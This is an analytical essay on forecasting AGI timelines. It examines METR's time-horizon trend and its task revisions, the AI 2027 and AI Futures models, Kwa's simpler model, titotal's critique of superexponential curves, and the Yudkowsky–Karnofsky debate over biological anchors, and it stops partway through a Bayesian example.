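Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. A trend line fitted to the leading models from GPT-2 to o3 shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR revised the suite in January 2026, expanding it to 228 tasks and increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares doubling times before and after the revision. The revised figure in the first row still uses the old estimates for models released before 2023.

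| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The doubling times get shorter down the table, which means growth has accelerated. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows between three and four times a year, and with one of 89 days, about seventeen times. The differences across each row reflect the change in tasks. The revision made the trend line steeper by lowering the horizons of earlier models (two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%) and raising those of later ones (GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%). METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

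Kwa and colleagues had trusted the slope because they expected errors in the choice of tasks to raise or lower all models' results together, but in this revision the results did not move together. The slope also changed when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems with estimated completion times. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

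Errors in the human timings appear to matter less for the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the series to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

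METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but this has not been tested. If it did, it has understated the length of those tasks, and the true trend is steeper than the published one. METR also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the revised suite, so its lengths for those tasks depended heavily on estimates.

Forecasters disagree about how long the faster growth can last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the revision, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. AI companies quickly increased the share of their computing budgets spent on this from a low starting point, which they can do only once. The post therefore expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

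Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which shows no sign of that slowdown. But METR had changed the suite again, this time adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The January revision alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, so small differences in doubling time between suites are weak evidence about whether growth has slowed.

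Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to forecast that AI will reach a horizon of one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR can check this forecast by measuring the horizon, without deciding what counts as AGI. A forecaster who wants to date an event such as the automation of coding must also assume that a particular horizon is enough for it.

### The two models behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project added that assumption in April 2025, when it published two timeline models alongside AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the coming years. Both models forecast when the superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a leading company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, which later replaced it.

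The first, the time-horizon extension model, combines the four inputs of any trend forecast (a starting level, a growth rate, a curve shape and a threshold) with the assumption that AI speeds up AI research as it gets closer to the milestone, so the remaining doublings take less calendar time. The forecasters gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model many times to get a probability for each date.

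With every other input at its median, the model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. The choice of curve, which alone shifts the forecast by 20 months, was a main target of a long critique that the blogger titotal published that year.

The second, the "benchmarks and gaps" model, starts from RE-Bench, the source of METR's seven research problems. The forecasters first estimated when AI would reach the level of top human experts on this benchmark. An AI could do that and still be far from replacing a coding team, because RE-Bench consists of self-contained problems with clear scores. They therefore listed what was missing:

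- completing much longer projects
- working in large and complicated codebases
- working without ready-made feedback
- handling several connected projects at once
- mastering skills specific to frontier AI development
- doing all this cheaply and quickly enough

The forecasters estimated how long AI would take to close each gap, added time for gaps they had not thought of, and shortened the total to account for AI's help with research. This addresses the objection that a high benchmark score does not show that AI can do a job. But the measured curve covers only the first part of the forecast, and most of the remaining time is based on the forecasters' judgement of gaps that nobody had measured.

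### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. It uses METR's series only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The calculation starts by converting growth per year into growth per unit of effective compute.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold per year while the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then requires about 2.15 times as much effective compute as the last. If chip shortages later cut growth in effective compute to fivefold per year, a doubling takes almost six months. A forecaster who extrapolates the horizon from dates alone would miss this slowdown, as well as any speed-up from AI's own contribution to research.

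The forecasters then extend the converted trend to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, to find the effective compute required. That value fixes one point on a second curve, which shows the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute up to that amount. They set the rest of the curve to match their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding.

The feedback runs through these quantities:

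effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Experiment throughput depends on both coding labour and the computing power available, so extra coders help less and less when experiments have to wait for chips. Large numbers of coders also interfere with each other's work. Under the default settings, quadrupling coding labour has only the same effect as doubling the coders' speed.

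The exponent β represents how much harder improvements become to find as software gets more efficient. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces growth only a tenth as fast after a hundredfold gain in software efficiency. Progress accelerates only if automation increases research effort faster than improvements become harder to find. The AI 2027 models had left this effect out. In them, doubling the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate, an assumption their builders hadn't noticed.

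When both models assumed superexponential growth, the new one forecast the superhuman coder about five years later than the time-horizon extension model did. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to a weaker effect of early automation, caused by the diminishing returns just described and lower estimates of how much AI helps researchers. It attributed about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute.

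The correction to early automation looked less secure within a year. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate in November 2026 to infer a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as in the past, for all reasons combined, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

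### Which inputs come from data

The full model has 33 parameters. The table lists the main inputs and where their values come from.

| Input | What it determines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | Starting level | Measurement |
| Current doubling time | Growth rate | Measurement, adjusted by judgement |
| Change in difficulty from one doubling to the next | Curve shape | Judgement |
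| Horizon an automated coder needs | Threshold | Judgement |
| Future growth in compute and staff | Speed of progress along the curve | Past trends and judgement |
| Current speed-up in coding | Strength of early feedback | Staff surveys, studies and judgement |
| Benefit of more coders or more experiment compute | Strength of later feedback | Judgement about hypothetical cases |
| Difference in research taste between top and median researchers | Value of better research choices | Judgement and a survey with 12 responses |
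| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | Pace after coding is automated | Inference from AI's progress on other skills |

Even the current doubling time is partly a judgement, because a forecaster has to choose which years to fit. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the median estimate from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR revised its tasks and newer models kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut his median for the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

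The shape of the curve depends on a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. At a value of 1, each doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, so the horizon grows exponentially. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% fewer additional orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. By one published estimate, changing this factor could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

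The builders prefer a value below 1 because they expect some future AI to outperform people on tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This conclusion follows if the premise is correct, but the timing remains open. The horizon could keep growing exponentially until well after coding is automated, and only then grow faster.

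The curve shape also determines how much the threshold matters. Suppose that the 80% horizon starts at half an hour, the first doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily. With a factor of 1, the horizon reaches one work-year after 48 months, and raising the requirement to 100 work-years adds another 27 months. With a factor of 0.9, the horizon reaches one work-year after 29 months, and raising the requirement to 100 work-years adds less than six. Someone confident in strongly superexponential growth can therefore be less precise about the required horizon than someone who expects exponential growth.

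METR's series does not directly affect the forecast after the automated coder arrives. From then on, progress depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would be faster than the last, so improvements in taste alone would keep accelerating progress. The model's builders call its translation from research ability to general ability very rough, and a forecast of TED-AI, the milestone that clearly reaches AGI, depends on that translation.

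The published forecasts also reflect the forecasters' own judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to his version. Grading these forecasts therefore tests the forecasters as well as the model, and testing the model alone requires grading its unadjusted output.

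### Anchoring the requirement to uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wanted to rely less on time horizons. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, one based on coding uplift and one on company revenue, and called the uplift method their favourite.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, the gain is 1. If the gain then doubles every six months, it reaches 32, an uplift of 33, after five doublings, or two and a half years. The forecasters also have to decide what uplift an automated coder would provide.

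Uplift is closer to the event being forecast than success on test tasks is. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate the trend in uplift if someone had measured it well every six months for a few years. He also finds it easier to guess what AI could do once it speeds up coding tenfold than what it could do once it reaches a given METR horizon. But uplift is hard to measure. In a METR experiment cited by the AI Futures Project, people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them, so forecasts that start from surveys of company staff may start too high.

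Accountants can measure revenue much more precisely, but revenue is less closely tied to ability. In its December post, the AI Futures Project extrapolated revenue at the leading AI companies from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold per year, to $100 trillion, or most of the world economy. The trend reaches that level at the end of 2031. A threshold of $10 trillion would make the date 20 months earlier, and threefold annual growth would make it about 20 months later. The group acknowledged that growth in fast-growing technology industries has always levelled off eventually and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

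Lifland and colleagues reported that adding the new methods hardly changed their dates but made them somewhat more confident. The added confidence is partly justified, because a flaw in METR's tasks would not affect a forecast based on revenue. But the same forecasters choose the end point for each method, so agreement between the methods may partly reflect a single opinion about how far away automated coding is.

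### A simpler model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, thought the AI Futures Model relied too heavily on time horizon, the metric he had helped to create. He regards it as too poorly defined to settle whether growth is superexponential. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has 8 parameters and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

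Two equations carry it:

rate of increase of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E) )

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. L is divided by 1 − f because, as in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI cannot do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again makes improvements harder to find as software gets better.

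Kwa designed the model to be cautious. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, and tasks cannot substitute for one another, so the unautomated ones always limit progress. The model has no time horizon, so it cannot include superexponential horizon growth. His median date for 99% automation is still in 2032, given as mid-2032 in one part of the note and late 2032 in another.

The parameter v, which Kwa calls automation velocity, sets how quickly automation increases with capability. Across his range of values for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 to 240 million times as much effective compute. He assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold per year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold per year. At that rate, the increase would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, before counting the speed-up from automation or the slower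 growth in compute that he assumes from 2029. The parameters v and β affect his date most.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his own simulations, they arrive after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish steeply. His model gives similar dates to the AI Futures Model without using time horizons, which eases the concern about that model's reliance on them. The agreement is weaker evidence for the dates themselves, because he took his parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around, and calls them educated guesses.

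He also wanted to test the model against data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible. The model describes what happens when AI automates AI research, and before 2025 AI had automated very little of it. Past data can therefore test the growth rates that go into the model but can barely test the feedback that distinguishes it from a simple extrapolation.

### Why the builders rely on task length

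The people who build these forecasts know most of these weaknesses and have published several of them. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that relying so much on METR's trend made him nervous, and he could not say whether an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of a month or of a hundred years. Three months later he, Lifland and Halstead still called the trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. To refute that claim, a critic would have to identify better evidence.

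Most benchmarks would be a worse basis for forecasts because they cover too narrow a range of ability. Developers often choose questions because current models fail them, and within a few years the best models score close to 100%, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress. No ordinary benchmark gives both GPT-2 and a 2026 model a meaningful score. METR's series puts both on one scale, which runs from two seconds to a working week, a factor of 72,000 or about 16 doublings.

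Human time also has a meaning outside the test. Nobody can tell from a score of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index which jobs an AI could do, but a horizon of one work-month at least suggests what kind of project to try it on. People can also argue about a threshold more easily when it is stated in human time, even if nobody can yet confirm it. For example, an engineer can say whether coding at an AI company ever involves indivisible pieces of work that take longer than a year.

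Some evidence suggests that the growth is not limited to METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier half of these tasks, but its performance improved at a similar rate on both halves. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These findings are encouraging for forecasts of coding automation, but they mean that the date of AGI could depend on the field with the shortest relevant horizon rather than on software.

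Finally, the forecasters do not claim that the trend can be extended forever. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, and says it would not confidently extend this one for thirty years. By that rule, the whole trend since 2019 can be extended to about 2034, but the faster growth that began in 2024 can be extended only to late 2029. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would reach one work-year before late 2029 and 100 work-years just after.

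## The case that the data cannot choose between rival models

Forecasters could be right about all the advantages of task length and still have little evidence for a particular date. Their critics argue that several models fit the same data about equally well but predict different futures, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. The forecaster then has to choose a model on other grounds, and the date depends on that choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument against forecasts from compute, and the blogger titotal made another against the models behind AI 2027.

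### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) is an imagined conversation with several generations of forecasters. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the retina to estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed, and AI would reach human level, around 2010. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached it in 2008. Computing power had grown almost exactly as Moravec predicted, but human-level AI did not follow.

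Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. An error about either of the other two can ruin the forecast even if the graph is accurate.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that chips and neurons also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details. If he is right, all six of Cotra's anchors rest on an irrelevant comparison, and wide error bars around each one do not correct for that.

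Yudkowsky also expected estimates of the compute requirement based on today's methods, or on evolution, to be usually too high, because researchers look for methods that need less compute and seldom forget the ones they have found. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past, which implied that researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. He found this absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. A steady halving time is a poor description of the discovery of new methods, though it can describe reductions in the compute a known method needs.

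### Karnofsky's bounds

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky argued that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions Cotra didn't make. Her report allows for AI built by an entirely different method, so Karnofsky treated its date as a soft upper bound.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer. The bound holds only if the brute-force training in Cotra's estimate works at all, and he suspected that a brain-sized network built exactly like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that a design close to GPT-3's would probably work with decades of further innovation. Estimates of the brain's computation can't settle this disagreement.

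Later events favour Karnofsky on this point, though nobody has trained the exact network Yudkowsky described. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up better than her challengers', but that her date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky can claim some credit on the date, because he expected AI earlier than she did.

Karnofsky used the anchors to set limits on reasonable opinion. He put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. For 2060, he could sympathise with any figure between 25% and 75%.

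Only part of his 50% probability of transformative AI by 2060 comes from the compute calculation. He reasoned that by then the largest training runs anyone was likely to need would be affordable, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived. He usually translates mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

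The bounding interpretation is easier to defend than a single date, but less informative. Two people who give probabilities of 25% and 75% can both say in 2060 that the outcome was compatible with their forecast. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky concedes that the anchors give someone who expects AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their mind.

Yudkowsky had also pointed out that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away, which fits Platt's Law, a half-serious rule attributed to Charles Platt that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not follow the rule closely. His own median was 40 years away, and several people who had used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less. This is a good answer to the charge that the method always produces the same date, but it also shows how little the method constrains the date, since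 people who read the same report had medians at least 25 years apart.

### A curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date

Forecasts based on task length avoid the comparison with brains but still require a choice of curve. In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 timeline models that focused mainly on this choice. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who did most of the work on the models, each assigned about a 40% probability to exponential growth in the time horizon and about the same to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

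A short calculation shows what that rule implies. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction a less, the first n doublings take:

d + d(1 − a) + d(1 − a)² + … = d × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

As n increases, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d ÷ a months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting length.

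In the earlier illustration, d is 3.6 months and a is 10%, so the limit is 36 months. If a is 5% instead, the limit is 72 months. A curve that starts from 40 hours then passes one work-year after about 18 months instead of 16, and 100 work-years after about 34 months instead of 26.

AI 2027 used an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Its superexponential curve therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

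The problem with the curve is that very different starting points and thresholds give nearly the same date. The infinity does no harm, because the simulation stopped following the curve at the threshold for a superhuman coder. Lifland's threshold was ten years of work. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve reaches that in 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, adds only eight months. With steady doublings every 4.5 months, it would add more than 13 years. A Reddit user ran the whole simulation from 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely date in mid-2026 and a median of 2035.

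The nanosecond test is somewhat unfair because it combines a nanosecond horizon with a 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated for AI with a horizon of about 15 minutes. If the 10% rule had always held, a doubling at the nanosecond scale would have taken about 16 years.

But the superexponential curve also makes forecasts less sensitive to realistic errors in the current horizon. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, a tenfold error shifts every forecast by 12 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the same error shifts the forecast for a horizon of one work-year by 6 months and the forecast for 100 work-years by 3 months. The date therefore depends less on the measured horizon and more on the reduction per doubling, which nobody has measured. The original model gave this reduction no range of uncertainty, so every superexponential run used exactly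 10%.

### The reasons given for the curve

One of the reasons Lifland and Jurkovic gave for expecting superexponential growth was that the delay between training a model and releasing it had shrunk, from a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. titotal replied that shrinking delays bring release dates closer together and make growth look faster than it was, so correcting for them would weaken the case. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument.

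They also pointed to the faster growth that METR had measured since 2024. titotal accepted that growth had sped up but noted that a switch to a faster steady rate, or a temporary boost from new training methods, would look the same.

Their conceptual argument is stronger. They guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because it requires fewer new skills. Each step is between five and six doublings, and six successive 10% reductions cut the doubling time almost in half, so the guess is consistent with the curve.

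titotal doubted that it was true even of people, and doubted it more for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer of them for long projects. An amateur might get through a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience. METR's tasks offer the guess little support. In Fithian's later re-analysis, equal multiples of human time added nearly equal difficulty beyond 30 minutes.

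Lifland answered that the argument was strongest for very long tasks. He thought that going from 100 to 1,000 years of work was probably much easier than going from one day to ten, but he was less sure about going from one week to ten. titotal asked what could cause such rapid progress. On the AI 2027 curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI. Computing power, data and staff hardly change in five weeks. A person on a very long project would spend part of it studying and learning from experts, but titotal argued that AI would need new training to do the equivalent, which would take longer than a few weeks.

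The objection is a good one for the far end of the curve, but it matters less for the forecast. Jurkovic's threshold was a month and a half of work and Lifland's was ten years, so neither of them needed the horizon to reach 1,000 work-years. For horizons up to those thresholds, the two sides were comparing intuitions.

### Testing the speed-ups against the past

Even the runs labelled exponential were superexponential in practice, because the simulation applied a speed-up to every curve for AI's help with research. At the start, AI made research about 1.1 times as fast. A day of work therefore produced slightly more than a day's progress, which slightly increased the speed-up for the next day, and the gains compounded until the superhuman coder arrived.

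titotal ran this equation backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which means that progress had become at least 66% faster by 2025. In the same document, Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. By titotal's calculation, the equation could match both the present multiplier of 1.1 and a multiplier of 1 in 2022 only if even a superhuman coder sped up research by a factor of just 1.17.

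A commenter suggested fixing the model by adding human progress and AI progress together and letting only the AI part grow exponentially. The AI part would then shrink towards zero further back in time, leaving the human part intact.

This was perhaps titotal's most useful criticism, because it tested an assumption about the future against something already known. Past data may be unable to confirm a model's feedback between AI and research, but here they showed that an equation was wrong about the past. The equation also had a large effect on the forecast, since removing the speed-ups from one version of Lifland's model delayed the median date by four years.

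Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had not had time to examine this part of the critique, which mostly concerned a version they had already replaced. They still thought it reasonable to include a speed-up.

### A graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a graph of a curve drawn through METR's data. titotal found that the graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The caption gave a 15% reduction in doubling time with each doubling, while the model used 10%. More seriously, no version of the model had produced the curve. Lifland confirmed that he and his colleagues had meant it only to give a rough sense of the forecast.

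Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, his co-author on the scenario, had compared new AI systems with this curve and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast. But the curve was an illustration, and matching it could not confirm a model that predicted something else. Lifland then plotted simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the scenario. He agreed that the published curve did not represent those runs and apologised.

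The AI Futures Project preferred its benchmarks-and-gaps model, which is less sensitive to the shape of the curve. The published method was to fit a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best human experts. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fitted ones. The fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's was September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer.

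### Several futures from the same record

titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was superexponential, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4% per doubling. The other accelerated more gently and never became infinite. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, titotal thought METR had been right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential.

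titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving plausible reasons for ignoring certain data points, and endorsed none of them. The table shows when each reaches the 80% horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

| Assumption | Jurkovic: 1.5 months of work | Lifland: 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
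| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Later measurements have ruled out the two fastest curves. Both put the 80% horizon at a month and a half of work by mid-2026, but METR's 50% horizon, which is longer, was only about a week in November. The curve that levels off has not clearly failed. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, it is now about 7 to 10 hours.

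Rival curves also fit the longer record. METR's 50% time horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months. The four curves below all match those two points. The last column shows when each would reach 100 work-years.

| Growth | Doubling time from April 2025 | Predicted horizon, November 2026 | 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
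| Steady throughout | 6.3 months | 15 hours | early 2034 |
| Steady, then faster from April 2025 | 4.3 months | 40 hours | spring 2031 |
| Each doubling 5% shorter than the last | 4.5 months, then falling | 45 hours | summer 2029 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 3.0 months, then falling | 1,100 hours | spring 2027 |

The measurement of about 40 hours in November 2026 counts against the slowest and fastest of these curves, but it doesn't show which of the two middle curves is right. METR changed its tasks twice after measuring o3, and its margins of error are far wider than five hours. Yet one of the middle curves reaches 100 work-years more than a year and a half before the other and becomes infinite in late 2032, while the other never becomes infinite.

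A forecaster can also change the result by choosing which data to include. With AI 2027's first doubling of 4.5 months, the 10% rule takes the horizon from o3's 110 minutes to 68 hours by November 2026, which is not far off. But extended backwards, the rule gives a horizon of 2 seconds in early 2016, three years before GPT-2 existed, so it is plausible only if the earliest models are excluded. Lifland and his colleagues left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of their graph because they thought horizons of a few seconds meant little, but titotal noted that they had kept GPT-3.5, at 8 seconds.

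The data rule out some models, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' case. But the remaining models still give dates that are years apart, and the dates differ most for the distant thresholds that matter most for AGI.

### Lifland's defence

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for finding the errors and paid a $500 bounty. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later edited this to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

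Lifland had already put an updated model on the website. It used a range of values for the reduction per doubling instead of a fixed 10%, and its median date for the superhuman coder moved to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still about 25 to 40%.

In the original model, Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability. In the update, growth eventually became superexponential in about 90% of runs, though often only after the horizon had reached a certain length. titotal objected that the recent acceleration could not support a delayed change, because in those runs growth was still exponential in 2025. Lifland's reason for the delay was again that the conceptual argument is stronger for longer tasks. He also noted that without built-in superexponential growth, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would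 be lower but still above 10%.

The deeper disagreement was about how to handle factors that seem important but that nobody has data on. titotal wanted a simple model with strong evidence behind each part, while Lifland wanted to include every important factor, by estimate if necessary. Lifland has a point, because leaving the reduction per doubling out of a model in effect sets it to zero. But a simpler model makes it easier to see which part of the forecast comes from data, which the AI 2027 write-up had not made clear.

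Lifland also argued that the model was the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see where the estimates came from and improve on them, as titotal's critique did. One commenter objected that being better than the alternatives does not make a forecast rigorous. Lifland accepted that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the model, and that he had probably tuned them to some extent to match his existing beliefs. The model had also shaped beliefs, since Kokotajlo had moved his own date to 2028 largely because of it.

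However, the scenario's date did not come from the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo felt at the time that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks. The timelines forecast came late in the project, when moving the story to another year would have taken a lot of work, and it served mainly to explain the forecasters' reasoning.

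Another commenter had read it similarly, as a check that the scenario did not contradict known trends. If that is right, passing the check is only weak support for 2027. titotal's six curves range from 2026 to never, so a scenario set in almost any year could have passed.

### What survives in the December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model addresses several of these criticisms. It replaces the speed-up equation with one that explicitly includes researchers, computing power and diminishing returns. It treats the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next as uncertain, and readers can run the model online with their own values, including ones that give exponential or slower growth.

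The newer model keeps superexponential growth, but now mainly because its developers expect the time horizon to eventually become infinite. The AI 2027 appendix had discussed that argument and left the question open. METR scores an AI's absolute success rate, and people also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. In December the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the argument depends on how one interprets the horizon. titotal's objection to the argument therefore still applies, and the model now relies on that argument more.

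There is still a fixed limit, but it is now an amount of effective compute. If the first doubling takes 2.15 times as much effective compute and each later one takes 10% fewer additional orders of magnitude, the horizon becomes infinite after about a 2,150-fold increase, whatever its starting value. This is an improvement, because the date now depends on how fast effective compute grows, which researchers can at least estimate. But the 10% is still a judgement. When one of the people who had commented on a draft of titotal's critique set the model to exponential growth, it predicted that the automated coder would not arrive until 2042.

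The builders said that changes to the model since AI 2027 had moved their forecast for full coding automation more than new evidence had. The new model may well be better, but the forecast moved by years when the evidence had changed little, so it depends heavily on how the builders describe the process. Lifland had partly allowed for this by putting his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, to account for unknown errors, when the old model gave December 2028. By December he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

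Kwa's model for METR does not assume superexponential growth and still gives a date around 2032, though from a different set of guesses. Rejecting superexponential growth therefore does not by itself imply a date in the 2040s.

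## Whether the distance to human-level AI can be estimated before it is covered

Even if forecasters agreed on the shape of the curve, they would still have to decide which point on it counts as AGI. New measurements can help them decide only if forecasters with different thresholds expect different measurements. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI needs a time horizon of one work-year and another thinks it needs 100. Both expect the horizon to double every 3.6 months in the meantime. If it does so for the next year, they will have been right about the growth rate but will have learned nothing about which threshold is correct.

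### What a training run without AGI rules out

Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to thresholds of 10²⁷, 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ effective FLOP, and assumes that AGI arrives as soon as a training run reaches the true threshold. A developer then completes a run of 10²⁸ effective FLOP, and the resulting model is not AGI. Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each threshold by the chance of that outcome if the threshold were correct, then rescales the products so they sum to one.

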